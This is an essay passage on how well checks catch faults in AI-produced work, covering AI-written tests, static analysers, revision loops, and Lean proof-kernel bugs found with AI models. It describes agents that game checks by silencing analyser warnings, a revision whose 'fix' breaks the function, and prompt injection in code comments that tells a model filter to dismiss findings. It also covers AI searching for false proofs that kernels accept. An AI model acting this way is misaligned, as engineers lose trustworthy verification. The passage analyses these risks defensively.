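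The tests a model writes don't always match the code it was given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, tested eight models on 22,374 variants of programs from widely used benchmarks. When a variant changed what the program does, only 66% of the tests newly written for it passed. More than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, even though they ran the changed code. The models may have remembered the well-known original or inferred its behaviour from names in the code.

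Haroon and colleagues count this as a weakness because they treat the change as intended. If the change had been an accidental fault, the same failing tests would have revealed it. Tests based on behaviour the model remembers can therefore help find faults in textbook functions, but the model has no memory of a hospital's own dose limit.

### Which inputs the model chooses

A test with a correct expected output will still miss a fault if its input doesn't trigger it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, studied AI-written test suites using 1,840 programming-contest problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human-submitted programs per problem. They measured the *detection rate*, which is the share of wrong programs that fail at least one test, and *verifier accuracy*, which is the share of problems for which the test suite rejects every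 known wrong program.

Three open-weight models each wrote 50 tests per problem. Many of the tests were wrong and had to be discarded, and the rest usually had a detection rate below 60%. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, verifier accuracy was 11.3% when the model wrote both inputs and outputs, and 23.4% when the model supplied random inputs and a correct program calculated the outputs. Even with correct expected outputs, about three-quarters of the suites accepted at least one wrong program.

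Ma and colleagues argue that models write tests for the mistakes models make and neglect the wider range of mistakes humans make. They report that AI-written test suites missed far more faults in human programs than in AI-written ones. They also plot the programs' error patterns using principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few so that similar programs appear close together. The AI-written programs form a tight cluster, while the human ones are widely scattered.

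This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison of patterns is only a plot, with no statistic for how tightly either group clusters. The human programs also come from many people and the AI-written ones from a few models, so the spread would probably differ somewhat even if a typical model's mistakes were as varied as a typical person's.

A test suite aimed at AI-like mistakes may not be ideal for AI-written code. Ma and colleagues also found that models' programs easily passed the models' own tests, and did much better on them than on AtCoder's official tests. This is likely because a model tests for the mistakes it can anticipate, which are also the ones it is most likely to have avoided in its program.

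Adding more tests of the same sort has limited value. Suppose each test has probability p of exposing a given wrong program, and the tests' successes have an average correlation of ρ. Ma and colleagues borrow a formula from survey sampling, by which n such tests are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ, so the detection rate levels off at about:

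1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If p were 10%, 50 independent tests would expose the program 99.5% of the time. If the tests were correlated with ρ = 0.05, 50 of them would be equivalent to about 14.5 independent tests and would expose it 78% of the time. Even an unlimited number of correlated tests would expose it only 88% of the time. These values of p and ρ are invented and the formula is an approximation, but detection rates in the experiments did level off below 100%.

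Combining tests from different models is more effective than using tests from one model, as the theory of diverse checks suggests. On problems from Codeforces, another contest site, average verifier accuracy over test suites of up to 50 tests was 20.1% for random tests from one model, 16.9% for those from another, and 26.3% for a mixture of the two.

Ma and colleagues' method, SAGA, gives a model ten correct human programs to study for each problem, along with wrong submissions and the programmers' later corrections. On 270 recent problems, it raised verifier accuracy from 16.7% to 32.6%. When the researchers removed the wrong submissions and doubled the number of correct programs, accuracy on Codeforces problems fell from 47.1% to 38.7%, so past human mistakes seem to contain information that correct programs do not. However, the wrong submissions SAGA used appear to come from the same collection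 used to score it, which may exaggerate the gain. A team building something new also has no such collection.

### Methods that need no expected output

Several older methods don't require stating the right answer for each input, so an AI author has fewer chances to introduce a misreading. Each method still assumes something about the program or its requirements.

**Crash detection under random inputs**, or *fuzzing*, assumes only that a program shouldn't crash. A computer runs the program on huge numbers of varied inputs and records any that crash it. Programmers often add *sanitizers*, extra instructions that make the program crash when a memory error would otherwise go unnoticed.

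Fuzzing finds only faults that show up as crashes, on inputs the harness can deliver. Neither of the drug pump's faults would normally crash it, though an arithmetic sanitizer could expose the overflow. An AI-written harness can also hide real crashes, for instance by catching every error or discarding unusual inputs as invalid. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, 37% to 57% of the tests that recorded a fault passed only if the program raised an error, so a test can treat even a failure as the expected result.

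In **differential testing**, the same inputs go to two separate implementations, and any disagreement means that at least one is wrong, though someone still has to find out which. The method assumes that the two programs don't make the same mistake on the same input, but Ron and colleagues' experiment showed that separate authorship doesn't reliably prevent this. If a second AI wrote another pump program from the hospital's rule, the two programs would probably disagree at the thirty-first dose of 1 mg, but if it worked from the first AI's summary, they would agree on all sixty doses.

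It is safer to compare the production program with a slow, simple version that people have checked or proved correct. The simple version must still meet the true requirement.

A third method, **metamorphic testing**, checks a relation that must hold between outputs, even when nobody knows what any single output should be. For example, if the pump refuses a dose, it must also refuse any larger dose of the same drug. The faulty pump refuses 4 ml, which contains 40 mg, but accepts 300 ml because of the overflow. This breaks the relation, so a tester can find the fault without knowing the 30 mg limit, but only if the harness tries volumes that large.

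The same relation cannot detect the misread daily limit, because a limit on each dose also satisfies it. Another relation would catch that mistake: if the pump refuses a single dose of 40 mg, it must not deliver forty doses of 1 mg within a day. But only someone who knows that the limit covers a whole day would write this relation, so an AI that misread the rule would have no reason to include it.

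Mutants, the deliberately faulty copies used earlier to expose weak specifications, can also be used to measure a test suite's strength. The usual score is the share of mutants that at least one test distinguishes from the original program, excluding mutants that behave identically to it. Scores for human-written test suites vary widely. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, the libraries' own tests caught 59% of the testable mutants in SciPy and 54% in Qiskit, but only 16% in pandas.

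A high mutation score is good evidence about tests only if mutants resemble real faults. Hamidi and colleagues built test suites that caught as many mutants as their whole pool of tests could, but these triggered only 32.2% of the hard AI-made faults. Suites chosen for *branch coverage*, which requires tests to take every branch in the code, triggered 38.9%. Their abstract, however, reports a marginal lead for the mutant-based suites. A typical mutant swaps one operator or number for another, whereas AI-written code often goes wrong because the request was ambiguous or the model misread it.

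The score also uses the original program as its standard. A test that requires the pump to permit sixty doses a day will catch any mutant that stops earlier, so it raises the suite's score while preserving the pump's fault.

### What a static analyser takes as given

Static analysers need no expected outputs either, but people configure them heavily. Many security rules follow data through a program. The analyser marks each value that comes from a *source*, a place where outsiders can supply data. It reports a fault if a marked value reaches a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous with hostile data, such as running a database command. The rules must also specify which functions pass the mark along and which remove it by making the data safe. People also decide which rules to enable, which folders to exclude, and which individual warnings to suppress, often with a comment beside the line.

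Suppose a hospital's website receives text from an outside company through a function called fetch_notice and puts it into a database command. If fetch_notice is on the list of sources, the analyser marks the text, follows it to the command and reports an SQL injection. If fetch_notice is missing from the list, the text is never marked, so the analyser reports nothing, just as it would for a safe program.

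If a language model wrote the list and wrongly treated fetch_notice as a trusted internal function, the same model, used as the AI assessor, would probably also classify the code as safe.

But a model can also supply entries that nobody had time to write. In the IRIS system, a language model gives the analyser CodeQL lists of sources and sinks. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) reports that IRIS detected 55 vulnerabilities, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone, and that the share of false reports fell by five percentage points. Models are well suited to this work because their training data covers many widely used libraries, though it covers much less about functions that exist only in one company's code.

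Adding the model's sources and sinks to an existing list can cause false alarms, but it can't hide a fault that the analyser would otherwise have reported. Replacing the existing list with the model's can hide such a fault, and so can adding a function to the list of those that make data safe.

A missing entry anywhere along the path is enough to hide a fault. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in telnetd, a program that lets people log in to a computer over a network. Telnetd inserted the value of a setting called USER into the command that starts the login program. An attacker could choose a value that added an instruction to skip the password. The flaw exposed more than 212,000 devices on the internet.

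The text passed through an unusual memory-management function before reaching the login command. CodeQL and another analyser, Joern, miss the flaw unless someone adds an entry specifying that data entering this function also comes out of it. Even with that entry, the analyser could not have determined whether a repair made the text safe. The first repair did not, and a second vulnerability based on it became public four weeks later.

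Other systems have a language model write whole detectors instead of filling in lists. Shakevsky and colleagues group two of them, KNighter and QLCoder, with IRIS, and note that none of the three confirms its reports by carrying out an attack.

In Antiproof, the researchers' own system, models first write detectors from a collection of known vulnerabilities and revise them until the detectors miss none of the known cases and raise few false alarms. Antiproof then runs these detectors on new software. For each suspicious place, a model tries to build a working attack, and a fixed program checks whether the attack succeeded, for example whether it gained access to a file. Antiproof detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, a rate over 60 percentage points higher than those of the analysers and similar systems the researchers compared it with.

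The attack step guards well against false alarms, but it can't find a fault that the detectors never flagged. The detectors learn from published vulnerabilities, so they may miss unfamiliar kinds. Models also read each product's documentation to infer which inputs an outsider could control. If a model wrongly classes an input as internal, Antiproof may not search the code that handles it.

AI can also filter an analyser's reports after it has finished. Agrawal and Ahi used a small language model to judge the reports of the analyser Semgrep on 25 open-source projects. False alarms fell from 225 to 20, and the combined system found all 170 vulnerabilities on the reference list. They compiled that list themselves, partly by manual analysis, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the filter discarded no real vulnerabilities. They also warn that an attacker could hide an instruction in a comment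 telling the model to dismiss a serious finding, so that the programmer would never see a fault the analyser had detected.

Suppressing warnings has the same effect and is simpler. A coding agent that must produce a clean report can make a warning disappear by fixing the fault, adding a comment that silences the warning, or excluding the file. Engineers can guard against the last two by keeping the analyser's settings in a file the agent cannot change and by running the analyser once with every suppression ignored.

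### Revising a program until the check is silent

Even if nobody tampers with a check, using its results as feedback changes what a pass means. Suppose an AI's attempt at a task has a 30% chance of producing a correct program, a 10% chance of producing a faulty one that passes the tests, and a 60% chance of producing one that fails them. After one attempt at each of 100 tasks, engineers have about 30 correct programs, 10 with hidden faults, and 60 that they know are faulty.

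Suppose the AI now tries again whenever a program fails. If every new attempt has the same chances as the first, it will end with about 75 correct programs and 25 with hidden faults. Retrying has produced 45 more correct programs, but it has also turned 15 known failures into hidden ones, and the tests can't detect any of the remaining faults. The real proportion of hidden faults may be higher, because the tasks that need many attempts are likely to be the ones the model misinterprets. Informative error messages have the opposite effect, because they make later attempts better than the first.

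In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 470 Python tasks and revise them using reports from two analysers, Bandit for security and Pylint for general quality. The model had up to ten rounds to remove the reported problems. The share of programs with a security warning fell from about 44% to between 13% and 15%, while the share that passed their functional tests rose from about 37% to 47%.

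One example from Blyth and colleagues shows how a warning can disappear without a proper repair. The program was meant to count the rows in a database table, and the original version pasted the table's name into the command. Bandit warned of a possible SQL injection. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder and supplied the name separately, which is the standard remedy when the text is a value. But the program uses SQLite, which doesn't accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new command always fails. The function then catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. They present this revision as having resolved two issues.

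The procedure rejects a revision that makes a working program fail its tests. If both the old and new versions fail, it keeps the one with less severe warnings from the analysers. Nearly two-thirds of the programs failed at the start, so the choice between versions often depended on those warnings alone.

Bandit also supplied both the feedback and the final security score, so the fall to about 14% can't show how many faults were fixed and how many Bandit just no longer detected. An analyser that played no part in the revision would provide a fairer test. Blyth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alrashedy and Aljasser, in which Bandit guided the revisions and the faults that CodeQL flagged fell by 30.8%.

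The 30.8% figure is hard to interpret. Blyth and colleagues give the starting rate of vulnerable programs as 40.2%, but give the final rate as 7.4% in one place and 9.4% in another. The second final rate is exactly 30.8 percentage points below the starting rate, so the "30.8%" is probably not a proportion of the original faults. It is also unclear whether CodeQL alone produced these rates, because the benchmark uses Bandit as well.

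The evidence from held-back tests is clearer. Ma and colleagues took AI-written programs that had passed the tests of the benchmark LiveCodeBench and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, which has its own tests. There, 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones failed. The programs had been filtered by LiveCodeBench's tests but not revised against them, so the result measures how many faults one set of tests can miss before any feedback. Feedback would give a model more chances to produce programs with faults that the tests miss.

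Held-back checks are useful only while engineers don't use the results to revise or choose the program. If they send failures on LeetCode's tests back to the model and accept the next program that passes, those tests have become a second filter, and the engineers need a third set to judge the result.

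## Faults found in proof checkers and verified programs

Even a proof of the right statement can mislead. The program may depend on something that nobody proved, or the proof checker may accept a proof that it should reject. Most of what engineers know about these failures comes from case reports, which show that a kind of failure occurs but not how often, because nobody counts the proofs in which nothing went wrong.

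### Faults just outside the proof

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown faults in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then translated each program with several compilers and compared the results, a form of differential testing.

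One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith exposed faults in CompCert too, but only in parts the proof did not cover. In a later version, Csmith found no wrong translations after about six years of processor time.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults in three systems in which several computers have to act as one. Some of the faults crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were where proved code met unproved code, such as the routines that send messages or write to disk. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers found none in the proved protocols.

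In both studies, the proofs held for what they covered. This suggests that a second check should focus its testing on the edges of the proved code rather than on its core.

### A compression program written and proved by AI

In early 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, as a Lean program called lean-zip and proved theorems about the new program. In slides for a talk that March (*Lean*, de Moura, 2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented lean-zip as proved "for every possible input".

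One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing data with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns the original data. In April the theorem covered data smaller than one gigabyte. According to slides from Lean (2026), by June a newer version had replaced this limit with one that the caller sets. In both versions, the theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or hostile files from elsewhere.

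*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Kiran Gopinathan tested the program in April. Gopinathan deleted the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not see that the code was verified and stop early. The agent then had a night to attack the program. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the program and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known faults in the C version.

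The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but the search did uncover two other problems.

The first was a buffer overflow in the Lean *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store a block of data, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the size requested. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round, and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes for an enormous block. The drug pump had the same kind of overflow, but this one was in the trusted base of a verified program. When Gopinathan wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval.

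The second was a *denial of service*, a fault that lets an outsider make a program unusable. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files took the size of the contents from the file's header and tried to reserve that much memory. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares that size with the real size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

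The same missing check in the archive reader could trigger both problems. If someone had tried to prove that the reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, the attempt would have exposed the denial of service. Fixing the reader would also have kept hostile archives from reaching the overflow in the runtime, although other Lean programs would still have been at risk.

Gopinathan calls the clean result for the application code the remarkable finding, and compares it with CompCert, where the faults were also in the unproved front end. But the result is weaker evidence for the proofs than it appears, because Lean's ordinary safeguards already prevent most memory faults. A Lean program without proofs might have done as well, and Gopinathan did not test one. The tools also looked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, so the 105 million runs did little to test the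 theorem that decompression restores the original data.

This experiment divided the work well. The AI agent chose where to look and built the test programs, while tools with fixed rules, such as AddressSanitizer and Valgrind, detected the memory errors. The agent's general praise for the code proved nothing, but anyone could reproduce the crashes. The weakness is that the tools would have missed errors in any part of the program that the agent never thought to attack.

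Engineers can change what they have to trust, but they always have to trust something. SampCert, for example, is a Lean library for *differential privacy*, a way of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Amazon uses it in a commercial service. According to the June slides from Lean, SampCert's developers bypassed Lean's compiler and wrote their own tool to turn the proved code into a running program. The service is therefore exposed to faults in that tool instead of faults in the compiler.

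### A false proof that two kernels accepted

The faults described so far let a verified program fail. A fault in a proof checker's kernel is potentially worse, because it can make a false theorem look proved. If a kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers rely on more than one kernel for protection. Anyone can export a Lean proof as data and check it with a separately written kernel. De Moura argued in March 2026 that an attacker would need the same bug in all of these kernels. According to the June slides, disagreement between independent kernels also exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

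On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious one could exploit the fault to get any theorem accepted. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The fault did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

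Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes the conjecture, which is that any whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. People have tried to prove it for nearly a century.

Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both accepted the disproof. On 28 July Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a repair one hour after the report, according to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

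The postmortem traces the false proof to two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel built a simplified helper definition for a certain kind of data type. The helper omitted some parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them. Nanoda checked those parts but failed to verify a name inside one kind of expression.

Each kernel checks the whole proof, so putting a separate trick for each in the same file wouldn't work, because each kernel would reject the trick meant for the other. The two faults have to overlap at a single step. They did here because Lean's kernel ignored whatever was in the unchecked place, and Kumar's proof put an expression there that Nanoda wrongly accepted. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the same gap could have held an expression that exploited a different fault in an outside checker.

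In the public security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) treats Nanoda's acceptance of the disproof as evidence that rechecking a proof did not protect against this flaw. That is misleading, because Nanoda did not have the flaw in Lean's kernel. It accepted the disproof because of a separate fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which had been public for days. That fault was repaired a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean flaw, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

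Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean repair, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such faults had only recently become available. If the model had read the report, timely updates would have been enough to stop it, but if it found both faults itself, an up-to-date kernel may offer less protection against the next search.

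### More faults in August and September

Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the July fault, "This is going to keep happening." Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe three more faults through which someone could get a contradiction accepted.

In the first, the kernel sometimes failed to detect that it could not determine whether an expression was a statement or ordinary data. Statements and data follow different rules, so the mistake let a proof use a rule that should have been forbidden.

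The second fault involved stored results. If the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it recorded that A equals C. But its comparison procedure was incomplete, and might have reported that A and C differ if it had compared them directly. The result of a check could therefore depend on the order of earlier checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then used it to produce two different false proofs.

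The third fault was in the Lean runtime, not in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object, and on a computer with enough memory that count could overflow. The runtime would then free memory that was still in use, and an attacker could use the resulting corruption to produce a false proof. According to the same notes, old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, could also make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases.

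The table compares two other kernels on the faults found in Lean's official kernel. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a rewrite of that kernel in Lean.

| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (July) | Did not have it, but accepted the false proof through another fault | Affected |
| Confusion of statements and data (August) | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have it |
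| Remembered comparisons (August) | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Memory corruption in the runtime (August) | Not affected | Not reported, but written in Lean |

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some faults with the official kernel, because it derives directly from that kernel. The July fault fits this description. But in the August case of statements and data, lean4lean seems to have been unaffected, while the separately written kernel accepted the false proof. A program's origin is therefore only a rough guide to which faults it will have.

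The runtime fault shows another way two checkers can share a fault. A kernel written from scratch in Lean might contain none of the official kernel's mistakes and still run on the same faulty memory code. A good backup kernel needs a different language and runtime as well as different authors.

In September the security company Trail of Bits described a fault elsewhere in the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 accepted as a correct proof of the theorem. Anthropic's complete formal proof has 13 million lines, far more than any person could read.

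The short proof used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and treat the result as proven. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the operation's definition in Lean's logic, and the proof used the two answers to derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the option adds an assumption that the compiler is right, and Lean lists that assumption when a user checks what the proof depends on. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem within about three hours of the report and the mismatch after five days.

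### Accident and search

Independent kernels protect well against accidental errors but less well against a search for invalid proofs that they accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that two kernels each wrongly accept one in a million invalid proofs, and that their faults are unrelated. A randomly chosen invalid proof would then pass both about once in a trillion times, which is very reassuring to a mathematician who has made an honest mistake.

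The figure means little if someone is looking for an invalid proof that both kernels will accept. That person doesn't choose proofs at random, needs only one that works, and can use published fault reports and the kernels' source code to decide where to look. In July, two unrelated faults were enough to get such a proof past both kernels.

This does not require anyone to have bad intentions. An AI that revises a proof until the checkers accept it is searching for something that passes, like one that revises a program until its tests pass. But kernel faults are much harder to hit by accident than gaps in a test suite. The July fault could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that people normally use would have caught the malformed expression. An AI system can do this if it can write programs within Lean that send definitions to the kernel,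 but not if it may only fill in ordinary proof steps.

### What kernels, comparator and the Arena each add

A second kernel helps when it rejects something the first accepts, as Nanoda did with both false proofs based on remembered comparisons. According to *Comparator*, the documentation for Lean's comparator tool, a user who runs only the official kernel must assume that it is correct, while a user who also runs Nanoda needs only one of the two to be correct. The July disproof got through because both kernels had faults.

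Using more kernels also brings more false alarms. Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on 150 valid proofs, and lean4lean rejects seven of them.

Comparator, which compares a submitted proof with the user's trusted file, mainly guards against cheating outside the kernel. It builds the submission in a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can change on the computer, and exports the proof as data before any kernel checks it. It also checks that the definitions behind the theorem are unchanged and that the proof uses only assumptions the user has permitted.

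The fault of 22 July did not affect comparator because the sandbox and the export kept the hostile program from running alongside the kernel that gave the verdict. The fourth step would stop the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under the settings in Lean's own example, which permit only three standard assumptions. But isolation does not help if the exported proof itself exploits a fault in the kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. According to later Lean release notes, several of the year's kernel faults could survive export in this way and reach comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as Nanoda.

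Comparator has a trusted base too. The user must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the trusted file. The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware must also work properly.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests the kernels themselves. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion with other Lean users, Breitner (2026) explains that the site deals only with exported proofs and leaves it to other tools to catch cheating outside the kernel. In February 2026 the site compared five checkers, and writing its tests had already exposed faults in the two outside checkers. By late November the site had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject.

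The official kernel, Nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but nine other entries each accepted at least one. Those nine made 29 such mistakes in total, on only 14 different proofs. If the mistakes had been random, they would have involved about 25. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof. Some overlap is unsurprising, because four of the entries seem from their names to be two pairs of related programs. The rest is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some cases are hard for almost everyone who writes a checker.

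A perfect score in the Arena shows that a checker rejects the false proofs in the collection, but it may accept others that nobody has thought of. Someone who knows the tests can also revise a checker until it passes them all. The Arena is still a good way to catch old faults that return, and it lets the author of a new kernel test for mistakes that other people have made.

The kernels also share a source that the Arena can't easily test. Breitner wrote in February that the specification for outside checkers was unclear, and asked whether it was just whatever the official kernel does. In January, Nanoda was accepting some oddly formed theorems that the official kernel rejected. This did no harm, but Bailey changed Nanoda to match. If developers settle such questions by copying the official kernel, a mistake in it can spread to all the others. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, this risk belongs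 in C, the common doubt that better individual kernels can't reduce.

### Whether these faults undermine proof checking

Faults in proof checkers are not new, and Machine Logic notes that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well as Lean. People now seem to be finding them faster. Lean's release notes for 22 July to 21 August 2026 describe five ways to get Lean to accept a contradiction, and people used AI models to help find or exploit at least four of them.

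Defenders of proof checking can reply that these faults are rare, public, reproducible and permanently repaired, and that nobody can say the same of a language model's errors. Most of this reply is convincing. The false proofs described here were demonstrations or attacks, and none of the reports mentions an established theorem that people had to withdraw. Once Gopinathan had reduced the Collatz disproof to a few lines, anyone could run it and see the kernel fail and the repaired kernel reject it. When an AI assessor approves a faulty program, the assessor has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining it may remove that error but may also introduce others.

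Because the proofs are stored, users can also run a repaired kernel on everything the faulty one accepted. By the Arena's estimate, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of computing time to check Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest entry needs about one minute. That library contains most of the community's work, so a fault doesn't have to leave lasting doubt about which results are sound.

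A fault in a proof checker is not always permanently repaired on the first attempt. After Lean's developers corrected the August confusion between statements and data, they found a copy of the faulty test in another file. They corrected the copy and added a further test based on a false proof from OpenAI's models. Repairs therefore need checking too, although a leftover fault like this is much easier to deal with than a recurring error in a language model.

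How rare these faults are also depends on who is writing the proofs. For people who prove theorems in the ordinary way, a kernel fault is probably a much smaller risk than a wrong theorem statement. For a company that accepts proofs from a capable AI system with an incentive to pass, the risk depends on how hard it is to find a false proof that the company's particular checkers accept. The five faults in a month suggest that the best models could find such proofs in mid-2026.

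The consequences would be greatest where a proof serves as official evidence. Brossard points out that the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the design matches its specification. Anyone who used Lean for such a proof would need to recheck it with a repaired kernel. Brossard advised users to install a nightly test version, saying that no stable release had the repair, but Lean's notes date a repaired stable release to 28 July, five days before the advisory. Certifiers who depend on a proof should record which checkers accepted it, and in which versions, so that they know what to rerun when someone reports another fault.

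## Physical tests of designs made by AI

In a physical test, an object's behavior does not depend on what the model that designed it predicted. Two AI models trained on the same data can both wrongly predict that a protein will bind to its target, but their agreement has no effect on whether it binds. Measurement is therefore the check that depends least on the designer's training data.

A physical test's independence from AI covers only the object's behaviour. To reach a verdict, someone must also choose the test conditions, use an instrument to turn the behaviour into a signal, interpret that signal, and set a pass threshold. Testers can use AI at each of these steps, often for the good reason that the work is slow.

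AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses AI to set the test conditions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes how language models turn a chemist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot. A language model then checks the instructions for mistakes, such as inconsistent units, and can repeat the check until it detects none. Checks that followed specific guidance made the procedures more correct. Unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts but sometimes added needless steps. The researchers tried 20 versions of the system on five experiments, but the robot could carry out only two of the experiments in full.

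A person still reviews the instructions before the robot starts, and should, because the model that wrote them and the model that checked them could both confuse milligrams with micrograms. The robot would then mix the wrong solution, and the instrument would accurately measure that wrong solution.

### Proteins that a network designs and scores

Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body. A *binder* is a protein designed to stick to a chosen target. Designers used to rely mainly on calculations of physical energy, and *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that the success rates of those methods were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets.

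AI networks that predict a protein's shape, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, can help identify which designed proteins will bind to their targets. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that screening designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar network raised the success rate nearly tenfold. But if only 0.5% of a method's designs bind, a tenfold improvement raises this to 5%, and 19 out of 20 approved designs still fail in the laboratory.

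In that work, an energy-based method produced the designs and a network scored them. BindCraft, a design program from 2025, uses AlphaFold2 for both. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that BindCraft starts with a random sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and uses AlphaFold2 to predict how the resulting protein would sit against the target. The program then works out which changes to the sequence would raise AlphaFold2's confidence in the contact, makes them, and repeats.

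Another network then rewrites the parts of the protein away from the contact, mainly to make it dissolve better. Finally, a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins makes a fresh prediction, and BindCraft discards designs whose scores miss fixed thresholds. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* calls this last prediction an "orthogonal check". It is a fairer test than a prediction from the version that guided the design, because BindCraft hasn't spent hundreds of steps searching for sequences that score well on it. But both versions are AlphaFold2, so they may well make the same mistakes about how proteins fold.

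Scores from the same family of networks that made the designs can make a method look successful before anyone has made a molecule. In *AlphaDesign*, which also builds designs with AlphaFold, 39.1% of the binders with 50 amino acids counted as successful by standard computational measures. Only 6% of the same binders met a stricter published standard, which requires, among other things, that the predicted positions agree within one ångström instead of two.

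AlphaDesign also scored higher on these measures than another method, RFdiffusion, for all but one target. But AlphaFold had guided the design of AlphaDesign's proteins and also provided the scores, so AlphaDesign might have scored higher even if its proteins bound no better. Only laboratory tests could show whether they bound better.

### What the laboratories measured

*Surface plasmon resonance* is a common laboratory method for measuring how tightly two proteins bind. The laboratory fixes one protein to a thin metal film and washes the other over it. Any molecules that stick change how the film reflects light. Repeating this at several concentrations lets the laboratory estimate the *dissociation constant*, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied. A lower value means tighter binding.

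According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. If every design they tested had passed the program's filters, AlphaFold2's predictions were wrong for nine in ten of the approved designs for the hardest target and for none of those for the easiest. The range is too wide to give a customer with a new target much idea of what success rate to expect.

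Two newer studies report counts. *ProteoCraft* (2026) covers designs for PD-L1, a protein that helps some cancers evade the immune system, and for IFNAR2, part of a receptor for immune signals. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent guided the design of binders for GM2A, a protein implicated in a rare disease of the nervous system. The researchers limited the search to 1,000 designs, selected 90, and sent them to the company Adaptyv Bio, which measured 89.

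| Study | Target | Designs measured | Bound | Did not bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProteoCraft* | PD-L1 | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| *ProteoCraft* | IFNAR2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* | GM2A | 89 | 9 | 80 |

Every design in the table had passed computational selection, so the last column counts the bad designs that were found only by measurement. For GM2A, these were 90% of the selected designs. No comparison of AI assessors with proof tools or static analysers has shown a second method catching so much, though predicting whether two proteins will bind is also much harder than reviewing a short program.

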